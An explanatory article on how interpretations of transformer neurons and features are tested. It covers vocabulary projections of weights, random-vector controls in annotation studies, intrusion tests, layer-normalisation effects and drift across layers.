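# How interpretations of transformer units are validated: top-token agreement, interventions and simulation scores

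## What is being claimed when a transformer unit is given a meaning?

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The models in wide use are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Training adjusts a transformer's millions or billions of numerical weights until its predictions are good. Engineers don't write the rules it follows, and the weights come without labels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to add labels afterwards. A typical result describes a single neuron with a word or short phrase, such as "units of measurement" or "past-tense verbs".

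Labels of this kind are easy to produce. In May 2023, OpenAI released machine-written labels for all 307,200 neurons of its earlier model GPT-2 and summarised the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Establishing whether a label is true is much harder, partly because "this neuron is about measures" can mean several things, and a test of one may be irrelevant to the others.

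*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word *unit* for any part of a network that can have a meaning of its own, and considers only units whose state on a given input is a single number, the activation. Besides neurons, the most common units today are the features of sparse autoencoders. The research group EleutherAI defines sparse autoencoders as decomposing a model's activations into a sum of sparse feature directions. Each feature has a scalar activation, which is zero on most inputs, and a direction that it contributes when active, so most of what follows about neurons also applies to features.

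### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

At every token position a transformer maintains a running vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a matrix with one vector for each item of its vocabulary. Each layer then computes something from the running vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that layers "read" from and "write" to, and that does no processing itself. Since writing is addition, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream with each token's output embedding (in GPT-2 the input and output embeddings are the same).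 The resulting scores are called logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities.

A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions. The feed-forward block works on each position separately and holds about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading of this block on which most later work rests. Leaving out bias terms, the output of the block for an input vector x is

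FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

where the sum runs over the neurons of the block. Every neuron has two weight vectors. Its *key* kᵢ meets the input in a dot product, and a simple function f, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the product into the neuron's activation. Its *value* vᵢ is the vector that the neuron then adds to the residual stream, multiplied by the activation. The names come from an older design, the neural memory, in which a query is compared with stored keys and the answer is a blend of the stored values.

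Unlike a neural memory, a feed-forward block does not normalise its coefficients to sum to one, and hundreds of its neurons can be active at once. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. So even a correct label for one neuron is not enough to describe its layer, let alone the model.

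### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

A value vector is a list of several hundred numbers and means nothing to a human reader. But it lives in the same space as the token embeddings, and this suggests a way to translate it. For every token w with embedding e_w, compute the score

score(w) = v·e_w

and sort the vocabulary by the result. This is the *vocabulary projection* of v, and the tokens at the head of the list are its *top tokens*.

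*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) justifies this with a short piece of algebra. Suppose a neuron with activation m adds m·v to the stream x. The score of token w changes from x·e_w to x·e_w + m(v·e_w). Under the softmax, this multiplies the token's probability by exp(m(v·e_w)), up to a constant that is the same for all tokens. The exponent has a static part, v·e_w, which depends only on the weights, and a dynamic part, m, which depends on the input. As long as m is positive, the input changes the size of the neuron's effect but not the order in which it ranks tokens, so we can compute that order from the weights without running the model.

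The top tokens for one value vector in GPT-2 include "kg", "percent", "yards", "pounds" and "hours". The top tokens for another include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Most readers would readily label the first vector "measures" and the second "drinks".

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the projection to the model's other weights, including the keys. They reasoned that if the residual stream is meaningful in terms of the vocabulary, then a vector used only to multiply the stream should be too. For a key k and a token w with embedding e_w, the product k·e_w estimates how strongly that embedding would drive the neuron.

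Both projections assume that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output, an assumption Geva and colleagues called naive when they first projected values this way. Projecting values also assumes that whatever a neuron adds to the stream is still there when the model computes its final scores.

### One neuron with two labels

A toy example with two dimensions and four tokens shows what can go wrong even when the first assumption holds perfectly. Suppose the neuron's key is (0, 1), its value is (1, 0), and f replaces negative numbers with zero.

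| Token | Embedding | Key projection | Value projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| tea | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| kg | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| yard | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The top tokens of the key are "kg" and "yard", and those of the value are "coffee" and "tea". If the current token is "kg", the stream is (0, 1) and the activation is 1, so the neuron adds (1, 0) and the stream becomes (1, 1). This changes the probabilities of the four tokens from about 14% (coffee), 15% (tea), 37% (kg) and 34% (yard) to exactly 25% each. If the current token is "coffee", the activation is 0 and the neuron adds nothing.

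Two researchers can give the same neuron different meanings without either being mistaken. One collects the inputs on which it fires most strongly, its *trigger examples*, and writes "measures". The other projects its value vector and writes "drinks". They are answering different questions, so it helps to give the possible answers separate names.

An *input claim* is about which inputs make a unit fire. For the toy neuron, "measures" is true as an input claim and "drinks" is false. A *direct-output claim* is about which tokens the unit's own output vector favours, ignoring later layers. As a claim of this kind, "drinks" is true and "measures" is false. A *causal-role claim* is about how the model's behaviour would change if the activation were different. If the toy model ends after this neuron, forcing its activation to zero on the input "kg" lowers the probability of "coffee" from 25% back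 to 14%, so the neuron has a causal role in predicting drinks after measures.

Suppose the model has another layer, which contains a neuron with key (1, 0) and value (−1, 0). On the input "kg", the stream reaches this second neuron as (1, 1). The neuron fires with activation 1 and adds (−1, 0), which returns the stream to its original value of (0, 1). If the first neuron is forced to zero, the stream reaches the second neuron as (0, 1), the second neuron does not fire, and the stream stays at (0, 1). The final probabilities are identical in the two runs, and the same holds for the other three tokens, so the first neuron no longer has any causal effect on the output. Both of its labels remain true, because its weights have not changed. It still fires on measures, and its value still points at drinks.

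The result holds only if the second neuron responds to what the first one wrote, and nothing uses the written vector before the second neuron removes it. If a later layer added (−1, 0) on every input, whatever the first neuron wrote, forcing the first neuron to zero would leave the stream at (−1, 1) and lower the probability of "coffee" to about 6%, so the first neuron would have a causal role. If a component between the two neurons used the vector and passed the signal on in another form, the first neuron would affect the prediction in a way that its top tokens do not reveal.

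Real models contain something close to this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues suspected this in 2021, because a model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, which would make it useful to clear away old information, and because they had noticed neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, as those of the second toy neuron do. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) then documented a case in a four-layer model. It involved an attention head, a part of the attention block that, like a neuron, adds its output to the stream. The output of one head in the first layer stayed in the stream almost intact until the third layer, where six of the eight attention heads together removed about 90% of it. When the researchers hid the first head's output from those later heads, 91% of it remained after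 the third layer's attention block, against 12% in a normal run. Most of the erasure was therefore a response to the first head's output, as in the toy. This is one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues leave open how common the pattern is elsewhere, but it shows that a direct-output claim can be correct and still be a poor guide to a component's effect.

Mismatches between what activates a unit and what it promotes also occur in larger models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war when amplified. Either description alone would mislead, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In other cases, a correct description of the input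 leaves the unit's function open. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences.

### Plausible, faithful and high-scoring

The labels in these examples all look sensible, but that is very weak evidence that they are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew a distinction that the field has used since. An interpretation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reasons. They argue that human judgement of an interpretation's quality can only measure plausibility, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the interpretation. An interpretation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine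 a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who see the highlights would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about explanations of whole predictions, where there is no record of the model's "reasoning" to compare an explanation with. Explanations of single units are somewhat easier to check. Anyone with access to the model can record a neuron's activation on any text, compute its vocabulary projection, or set the activation to zero and observe the output, so each of the three claims can be tested against measurements. It is still difficult to choose what to measure, since nobody can try every text or every intervention, and to summarize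 the results in a score.

Different scores can rank the same labels differently, even when the claim and the data are fixed. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets. The test data are six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three. Recall, a common score, is the share of the firing pictures that fit the label. It is 1, the maximum, for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, another score, is the share of the pictures fitting the label on which the neuron fires. It is only 0.5 for "animal", but it is 1 for "dog", even though that label misses the cat. Reporting only one of these scores therefore doesn't show that a label is right. Both scores concern the input claim, and neither measures the neuron's effect on the model's output.

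Any test of an interpretation must be able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this condition for checks on explanations, and cites earlier findings that some explanation methods return the same output after the model's weights have been randomised. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An interpretation is an approximation and loses information, so it will be wrong on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider searching for single counterexamples unproductive, and ask instead how faithful an interpretation is, for which models and on which inputs. This approach seems right for unit labels too, but it makes the choice of test inputs more important, because a label can be accurate on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and poor everywhere else.

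### From word lists to two-sided tests

Work on labels falls roughly into three periods. In the first, from 2020 to 2022, researchers mostly worked with the vocabulary. In 2020, Geva and colleagues had people look for patterns in the examples that triggered each key, then compared values with the tokens that followed those examples. In 2022, researchers focused more on top tokens, which graduate students inspected for shared concepts, and Dar and colleagues also projected attention weights onto the vocabulary.

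In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human annotator with GPT-4, which produced the 307,200 labels. Each label was a short sentence, called an explanation, with a simulation score that measures how well a language model can predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. This made it possible to label and grade an entire model, but it also shifted attention to the inputs that activate a neuron. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that the explanations describe behaviour as a function of the input text and leave out downstream effects. Later that year Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested the same explanations both as input claims (the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept) and as causal claims (the neuron mediates the concept in the model's behaviour).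 Even the most confident explanations had high error rates as input claims and showed little or no causal effect when tested as causal claims.

Since 2025, it has become more common to test descriptions against both a unit's inputs and its effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues check each description of a feature against the inputs that activate it and against the text the model writes when they amplify it. The newest proposal, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) by Mark Oskin of the University of Washington, names each component for both what drives it and what it produces, and accepts a name only if the tokens involved have something in common and the model's behaviour supports the name. Most of Oskin's measurements come from a single small model that he trained himself. In that model, reading a value vector on its own only narrows what a neuron writes to about a seventh of the vocabulary,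 so he bases the output names on the predictions that each neuron actually drives.

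## What does it show when people recognise a concept in a unit's top tokens?

It is easy to find a few value vectors whose top tokens suggest an obvious label. To learn how common such vectors are, Geva and colleagues drew value vectors at random from two models in 2022 and had graduate students in natural language processing read each vector's top tokens. WikiLM, which was trained on Wikipedia articles, has 16 layers and a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, many of them fragments of words. Geva and colleagues drew ten vectors per layer, which gave them 160 of the roughly 65,000 in WikiLM and 120 of the roughly 36,000 in GPT-2.

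### Reading 280 lists

For each vector, an annotator received the 30 top tokens and looked for patterns that at least four of the tokens shared. The annotator could describe each pattern in a few words, and had to class it as semantic (mammals, for example) or syntactic (past-tense verbs). For WikiLM there was a third class, names, because names make up so much of its vocabulary. Its lists also came with a short dictionary or Wikipedia description of each word. Annotating a vector took 8.5 minutes on average.

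The paper reproduces one completed sheet, for a vector in WikiLM's sixth layer. The annotator put 24 of the 30 words into a pattern of positions and directions, among them "front", "rear", "upstream" and "northbound". The annotator also put three words ("Name", "surname" and "name") into a pattern called "naming", although the instructions were to ignore any pattern with fewer than four words. The annotator didn't assign "hind" to any pattern, perhaps because the automatic description next to it defined a hind as a kind of fish.

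Annotators linked 55.1% of the top tokens to a concept in WikiLM's lists and 37% in GPT-2's, or about 11 of the 30 tokens in an average GPT-2 list. The share varied by layer, from 40% to 70% in WikiLM and from 20% to 65% in GPT-2. Annotators found an average of 1.5 concepts per vector in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2.

Geva and colleagues argue that these figures are too low. Annotators see tokens without any context, and many of the tokens are rare words, homonyms or fragments. Some patterns also require knowledge that a reader may lack. The paper's examples are "villages in Europe near rivers" and negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever" that occur mostly in negative sentences and questions. Annotators surely missed some patterns like these. But the same difficulties arise with a meaningless list, and a reader who searches it hard enough for river villages may find some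 by luck. The completed sheet contains an error in each direction, a missed "hind" and an undersized "naming". The argument therefore supports a higher raw percentage more than a wider gap between meaningful and meaningless lists.

### Why random vectors give readable lists too

To measure that gap, the researchers repeated the exercise with 10 random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. They also had people annotate the top tokens of 10 complete feed-forward outputs per layer.

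| Share of top tokens tied to a concept | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Outputs of whole feed-forward layers, without stopwords and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

People can find concepts in the top tokens of a random vector, even though the vector has no content, because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A vector that scores one of these tokens highly will tend to score the others highly too. For random vectors of this kind, the correlation between the scores of two tokens is roughly the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

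Suppose that all embeddings have the same length, that scores are normally distributed, and that the cosine for "cow" and "goat" is 0.7. To enter the top 30 in GPT-2's vocabulary, a token needs a score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and any given token has a 0.06% chance of reaching it. If "cow" scores 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, the chance for "goat" rises to about 13%. A few tokens that score high by chance can therefore make similar tokens more likely to enter the list, which can then appear to have a theme.

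A search by Dar and colleagues illustrates how related tokens share directions. They averaged the embeddings of "cm", "kg" and "inches" and ranked GPT-2 medium's value vectors by their dot product with the average. The best match's top tokens included "miles", "pounds", "ounces" and "acres". Some patterns are even easier to find because GPT-2 has separate tokens for "thank", "Thank", "THANK" and "thanks", so four forms of one word are enough to satisfy the four-token rule.

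Random vectors thus score about two fifths as high as the value vectors in each model, and only the excess over them is evidence that training put concepts into the value vectors. In GPT-2, the excess is concentrated in semantic concepts, to which annotators assigned 24.9% of the value vectors' top tokens, against 4% for the random vectors. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves about 12% for syntactic patterns in both cases, so a syntactic pattern in a GPT-2 list is not evidence of anything learned. In WikiLM, annotators found no semantic or syntactic concepts in the random lists, so names must account for those lists' entire 22.7%, which is about what one would expect from a vocabulary full of names.

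The control is small. If 10 vectors were the entire control for GPT-2, then 4% of their 300 tokens is 12 tokens, or three patterns at most, and one more pattern would raise the figure above 5%. The paper doesn't report how often two annotators agreed or whether they knew which lists were random. The second omission is more worrying, because someone who knows that a list is random has little reason to spend eight minutes on it. Still, bias alone would have to be very strong to produce a sixfold difference in semantic concepts.

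The study is therefore good evidence for the direct-output claim that value vectors, as a group, favour sets of tokens with related meanings far more often than untrained directions do. The lists involve no input text, so they aren't evidence for input claims. They also don't establish a vector's causal role, which Geva and colleagues tested separately by amplifying ten vectors whose top tokens were harmless and measuring the toxicity of the model's text.

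An unreadable list also doesn't show that a vector is unimportant. The complete output of a feed-forward layer matters to the model, yet its top tokens were less readable than those of random vectors in both models. Geva and colleagues take this as a reason to study value vectors one by one.

### Sampled vectors and chosen examples

The 2022 study sampled its vectors at random, so we can use them to estimate what share of all GPT-2's value vectors have a given yes-or-no property. The margin of error is about nine percentage points for the full sample of 120 vectors but about thirty for the ten from a single layer, so differences between layers are less reliable.

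The best-known examples from Dar and colleagues are a different kind of evidence. The researchers looked through all 384 attention heads in GPT-2 medium and chose a few by hand to display. Some of the printed lists omit pairs that match a token with itself, and some keep only tokens that occur in a collection of film reviews, which removes many fragments.

For the feed-forward layers, they did draw key–value pairs at random, but only from pairs whose two lists of 100 top tokens overlap by at least 15%. Two unrelated lists of that length would share 0.2 tokens on average. About 5% of the model's 98,304 pairs pass this filter, or roughly 4,900. The resulting examples are impressive. In one pair, both lists contain names of months. Another pair has sports, and a third has words for thoughts and memories.

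Dar and colleagues state these choices openly, and their examples show that readable heads and pairs exist, but not how many. The printed examples would be the same even if none of the other 93,000 or so pairs made sense to a human reader. The filter also guarantees part of what a reader is likely to notice, which is that a neuron's key and value concern the same topic. The paper's comparison of matched and shuffled pairs is better evidence for that claim, since it does not depend on the filter.

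Searching for a topic has a similar effect. The query for units of measurement returned the best match among nearly a hundred thousand value vectors, so a good match for a common topic is not surprising. For the queries on animals and programming languages, the paper shows the second- and third-ranked results. A successful search shows where a concept can be found in the weights, but not whether a typical value vector has one.

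### Writing the label after seeing the list

Even with random sampling, the annotator still reads the list first and then chooses a label to fit it. There are very many possible labels, and some will fit by accident. Suppose a list contains 30 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, with no clustering of related words. A category that covers 5% of the vocabulary, as plural nouns might, has about a 6% chance of supplying four or more of them. An annotator looking for any of twenty such categories will find at least one about 70% of the time. A narrow category that covers 0.1% of the vocabulary has only about a one in 36 million chance of supplying four or more tokens.

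Narrow labels are therefore much stronger evidence than broad ones, although clustering among embeddings makes them more likely to fit by chance than this calculation suggests. The 2022 totals give a token in a list of months the same weight as one in a list of plurals. Comparison with random vectors corrects for this on average, because annotators were equally free to invent labels for those, but it doesn't show whether the label on any particular vector fits by chance.

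Even when a list clearly has a theme, several labels may fit it. In the paper, the list for the GPT-2 vector with "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" goes on to "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". "Drinks" describes the first four, "food and drink" covers almost all of them, and "things one pays for when going out" might fit even better. These labels lead to different predictions about tokens further down the list. For example, "bread" should score highly if "food and drink" is the right label, but not if "drinks" is. The annotation protocol ends when the annotator has written the label, so nobody tested these predictions.

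A label would not be hard to test. One person could write it from the first 30 tokens, and another could use it to pick out tokens 31 to 60 from a list that also included random tokens. If the second person did no better with the label than without it, the label would have failed. This would test the label itself, though only for the direct-output claim, whereas the 2022 percentages measure how often people find something to write.

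Chang and colleagues devised a related test, the word intrusion task, in 2009 for topic models, which are statistical models that sort the words of a collection of documents into themes. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) explains that the annotator sees a topic's top words together with one word from a different topic, and has to find the intruder. This is easier when the topic's words are more coherent. The task has a right answer, and the annotator doesn't have to invent a label.

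The task soon spread to word embeddings, the vectors for single words that preceded transformers. *SPINE* (2017) tested 300 randomly chosen dimensions out of 1,000 by mixing four of each dimension's top words with an intruder. Guessing among five words succeeds 20% of the time, so a dimension can clearly fail. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) took the intruder from the top 10% of words on another dimension. Three annotators found the intruder less often for ordinary dimensions than for independent components, which are directions that a statistical procedure extracts from the same embeddings. The test can therefore distinguish better directions from worse ones.

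*Word Equations* (2020) came closest to testing labels. Its annotators did the intruder task both with and without the dimension's label as a hint, and did better with it (p = .040), so the label contained information about which words belonged together. The effect is only just significant, but the design could be applied to value vectors with little change. It would still need random vectors for comparison, because embeddings cluster, which can make a meaningless list coherent enough for people to spot the intruder.

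Another remedy is to say in advance what the list should contain, which leaves an annotator far less freedom than accepting any theme would. Dar and colleagues did something close to this when they fine-tuned the top three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They subtracted the old weights from the new and projected the differences onto the vocabulary. If the projection works, words of praise and criticism should appear, and they often did, with "amazing" and "masterpiece" in some lists and "incompetence" in others.

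The paper also reports how often this experiment failed. The researchers sampled four differences from each of the three layers for both feed-forward keys and feed-forward values. All 12 key differences had a relevant pattern, and none of the 12 value differences did. The samples are small, and each vector had two chances to succeed because the researchers inspected both the difference and its negative. But projecting onto the vocabulary is most directly justified for values, and a display of chosen examples could have left out their failure.

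### Below the top 30

Thirty tokens are 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and the scores of the rest can decide a prediction. In a 2026 example from the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, a model scores each candidate token by adding three contributions: one directly from the current input, one through attention and one through the feed-forward block. Each contribution is largest for a different wrong token (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), and only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three. Anyone who read only the top of each list would see three unrelated errors and miss "E".

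A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Every vector has 30 top tokens, whether their scores are far above the rest or barely above that of token 31. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) use the kurtosis of the scores over the whole vocabulary, which does reflect this difference. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the scores after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 30 tokens out of 50,000 stood ten standard deviations above an otherwise normal distribution, the kurtosis would be about 8. An annotator who saw only the 30 tokens in order could not tell this distribution from a normal one.

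Avrahamy and colleagues compared random neurons with "concept vectors", neurons that earlier researchers had selected because each promotes one clear concept. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. In a later version of OLMo, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, which suggests that the model learns this structure. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the concept vectors already had clean vocabulary projections. It usefully shows that kurtosis tracks readability without an annotator, but it doesn't show that a readable label is true. Kurtosis can also mislead when a few badly trained tokens have embeddings of extreme length, so Avrahamy and colleagues exclude the known cases.

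They argue that most neurons mix several concepts, in which case a label based on the first 30 tokens would cover only part of what the vector favours. One way to look for the rest is to describe the top tokens, remove them from the list and repeat. Avrahamy and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2. To score a description, they had a language model write texts that matched it and texts that did not, and checked whether the neuron fired significantly more on the matching ones. Descriptions of the successive slices of the list did no better than chance. With their own method, which searches near the neuron's weight vector for directions with high kurtosis, 46% to 47% of descriptions passed the same test, against 17% to 24% of random ones. The test covered input claims, and the pooled results don't show how well the first slice would do alone. But they suggest that when a neuron has several concepts,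 these don't appear one after another down the ranking.

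## When do top tokens misreport what a unit writes?

The top tokens of a value vector can share an obvious theme and still be misleading about how the vector affects the model's predictions. Later layers may erase what a neuron writes, as in the toy example. Layer normalisation then rescales the whole stream before the model takes dot products with the token embeddings.

The dot product v·e_w equals the change in a token's logit per unit of activation only if the logits are a linear function of the residual stream and layer normalisation and bias terms make no difference. The neuron's layer must also use the same coordinates as the output, and later layers must pass v on unchanged.

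GPT-2 meets the linearity condition because its output step only multiplies by the embedding matrix. Dar and colleagues point out that BERT, RoBERTa and T5 put a small non-linear network before that matrix, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to them. Bias terms are mostly harmless, because adding the same constant on every input doesn't change which tokens a neuron promotes. The other conditions cause more problems.

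### Neurons that promote no token

Dar and colleagues project weights without layer normalisation, arguing that it changes the size of an update but not its direction, and they report that this works well. They do apply it to the residual stream before projecting, which makes the resulting token lists easier to read.

However, a neuron can make the model less confident without favouring any token, by making the stream longer. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the model has two tokens, "coffee" with embedding (1, 0, 0) and "kg" with embedding (0, 1, 0). Normalisation rescales the stream to length 5. If the stream is (3, 4, 0), it already has that length, so the logits are 3 and 4, and "kg" gets a probability of 73%. Now a neuron adds (0, 0, 12). This vector has a dot product of zero with both embeddings, so its vocabulary projection is zero for both tokens. But the stream becomes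 (3, 4, 12), which has length 13. Rescaling it to length 5 reduces the logits to about 1.15 and 1.54, and the probability of "kg" falls to 60%.

In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues described neurons in language models that regulate confidence through directions that barely overlap with the output embeddings. In a model like GPT-2, the embeddings span the entire stream, so even these neurons have a non-zero score for some token. Their scores are small compared with the length of their value vectors, but an annotator who sees only the ranking can't tell. The top tokens may look meaningless or seem to share a theme, as with random vectors, but either way the annotator can't learn from them what the neuron does.

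### Two ways to read a key

The algebra of the output step justifies projecting values but not keys, because the model multiplies the stream by keys rather than adding them to it. Dar and colleagues therefore looked for an equivalent multiplication in terms of tokens.

Let E be the matrix whose columns are the token embeddings, so that xE lists the stream's scores for every token. Let E′ be a right inverse of E, which is a matrix satisfying EE′ = I. Then

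x·k = (xE)(E′k)

The left side is the product that determines the neuron's activation. The right side is a sum of the stream's token scores, weighted by E′k. If the token scores are meaningful, E′k should be too.

Because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, E has many right inverses. The standard choice is the pseudo-inverse. In practice, though, Dar and colleagues use the transpose of E, which gives the plain dot products k·e_w. The two can rank tokens in very different orders. Take a key of (2, 3) and three tokens:

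| Token | Embedding | Score by transpose | Score by pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (2, 0) | 4 | −0.33 |
| tea | (2, 1) | 7 | 1.33 |
| kg | (0, 1) | 3 | 1.67 |

The pseudo-inverse reproduces the neuron's behaviour exactly. A stream of (1, 0) has token scores 2, 2 and 0, and weighting them by the last column gives 2, the true dot product with the key. For a stream of (0, 1), the same calculation correctly gives 3. The transpose gives 22 and 10, so (1, 0) wrongly appears to drive the neuron harder. The transpose does correctly give the neuron's response when the stream contains only a single token's embedding, which is the case at the bottom of the model but not higher up.

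Dar and colleagues prefer the transpose because people read only the top of the list. The pseudo-inverse is exact when we keep all 50,000 entries, but its largest entries represent the vector poorly. They need to be able to recover approximately the right dot products after keeping only the k largest entries of each projection and setting the rest to zero. They call this property *keep-k robust invertibility*.

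Dar and colleagues tested this on 300 random vectors, comparing the true dot products with those computed from the truncated projections. With k = 1,000, the cosine similarity was 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the pseudo-inverse. In GPT-2 medium, the transpose also did better for k between 10 and 500, both on random vectors and on feed-forward values, while the two methods performed about equally on hidden states (the contents of the stream during a run). For very large k, the pseudo-inverse did better. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse was better at most values of k but gave erratic results, so they still recommend the transpose there because it is more predictable.

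Choosing a readout matrix to suit short lists doesn't explain why so many key lists have themes. The matrix was chosen by a numerical criterion measured on random vectors, which have no meaning to bring out, and nobody compared the two matrices by how sensible their lists looked. But the theory predicts that E′k should be readable, and the lists come from a different matrix. A readable key list shows that the key has large dot products with related embeddings. It doesn't by itself show that the neuron computes its activation from those tokens' scores, so a claim about the neuron's inputs based on the list needs checking against real inputs.

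### Tests that don't use top tokens

Dar and colleagues also ran two experiments that don't rely on people reading lists of tokens. In the first, they tested whether the vocabulary could serve as a common coordinate system for separately trained models. They took two models from MultiBERTs, a collection of 25 BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, and projected each model's weight vectors of one type, such as the feed-forward values, onto its own embeddings. They then computed the correlation between every projected vector in one model and every projected vector in the other, and averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers. Finally, they used an algorithm to match the layers one to one so that the sum of these averages was as large as possible.

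Each layer tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model, for every type of weight. A random one-to-one matching would pair only one layer correctly on average. When the researchers compared the weights without projecting them, the matching looked random.

The raw comparison predictably fails, because nothing in training aligns the coordinates of models with different seeds. Its success after projection means that the relation between a layer's weights and the token embeddings is partly the same in independently trained models. The projected comparison works for BERT despite the non-linear output step. But each layer score averages over a huge number of vector pairs, so a weak tendency shared by many vectors is enough to produce the result. The layers would also match if they shared only a tendency to favor rare word fragments.

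The second experiment, called stitching, joins two models. Dar and colleagues took the three layers of the small GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on film reviews from the IMDB website, and fed them the hidden states of GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers and a wider stream. To convert between the two, they multiplied each hidden state by GPT-2 medium's embedding matrix, which turned it into token scores, and then by the pseudo-inverse of the smaller model's embedding matrix. They did not train the connection. (Nobody had to read the token scores, so the exact inverse was the better choice here.)

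Three of the 11 random seeds produced a classifier with about 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The test set has 25,000 reviews, so sampling error can't explain this result, and the mapping through the vocabulary must preserve some information about sentiment. But the other eight seeds did not do significantly better than guessing, and the three successes occurred only when the hidden states came from the top layers of GPT-2 medium, where the stream is closest to the output.

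These two experiments are good evidence that the vocabulary is not an arbitrary set of axes for the space as a whole. A large share of the labels could still be wrong, because neither result would change noticeably if the projections of a few thousand neurons were misleading.

### Weights that write for another reader

In the same film-review classifier, the changes to the feed-forward keys were readable, but those to the values were not. Dar and colleagues found a similar split, which they call curious, in the attention block. Changes to the query, key and value matrices, which read from the residual stream, were readable, while changes to the output matrix, which writes to it, were not.

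One possible explanation is that the classifier no longer used the output embeddings, and instead ended in a new classification head that only has to tell positive from negative. A neuron can help the head by writing along any direction the head responds to, and that direction need not resemble the embedding of a word like "masterpiece". The weights that read from the stream still receive input from nine lower layers that fine-tuning left unchanged, and this input is still organised around words. If this explanation is right, the changes to the values should line up with the head's weights, which would be easy to check.

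The same problem can arise in an ordinary language model. A neuron in an early layer writes into the residual stream, which dozens of later components use before the output step does. Its value vector may be well suited to one of those components even if its projection onto the vocabulary means little.

### Coordinates that change between layers

The *logit lens* projects the stream itself onto the vocabulary after each layer, as though the model ended there. Its readings make sense in the last layers but are usually fragments in earlier ones. One explanation is drift, meaning that the middle layers may represent the same content in different coordinates. A fixed change of coordinates would be a fairly minor problem, since one matrix per layer could undo it.

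In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) studied 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2. He projected what each block adds to the residual stream into token scores, then computed the angle between those scores and the model's final logits. At 0° the block pushes directly towards the eventual prediction, and at 90° it pushes neither towards nor away from it overall. The attention blocks stayed between 75° and 96° at every layer. The feed-forward blocks stayed near 85° for most of the model and reached about 55° only at the end. On average, the model's final prediction did not become the top-ranked token for good until layer 9.

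Drift explains some of this. Oskin found that a single rotation, fitted without using the concepts, predicted well how a set of concept directions moves from layer to layer (R² = 0.93). But over the layers in which the prediction forms, the best rotation captured only 38% of the change, and most of the final state was new material. In these models, even a perfect correction for drift would leave many early outputs with little direct connection to the predicted token.

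Oskin concludes that the early layers work in directions that the output step discards. His angles don't quite establish this, because a block that strongly promoted tokens unrelated to the final prediction would also have an angle near 90°. He also measured whole blocks, where the outputs of individual neurons may partly cancel out. The work is a single-author preprint on small models, and the angles come from the five of nine training runs that converged.

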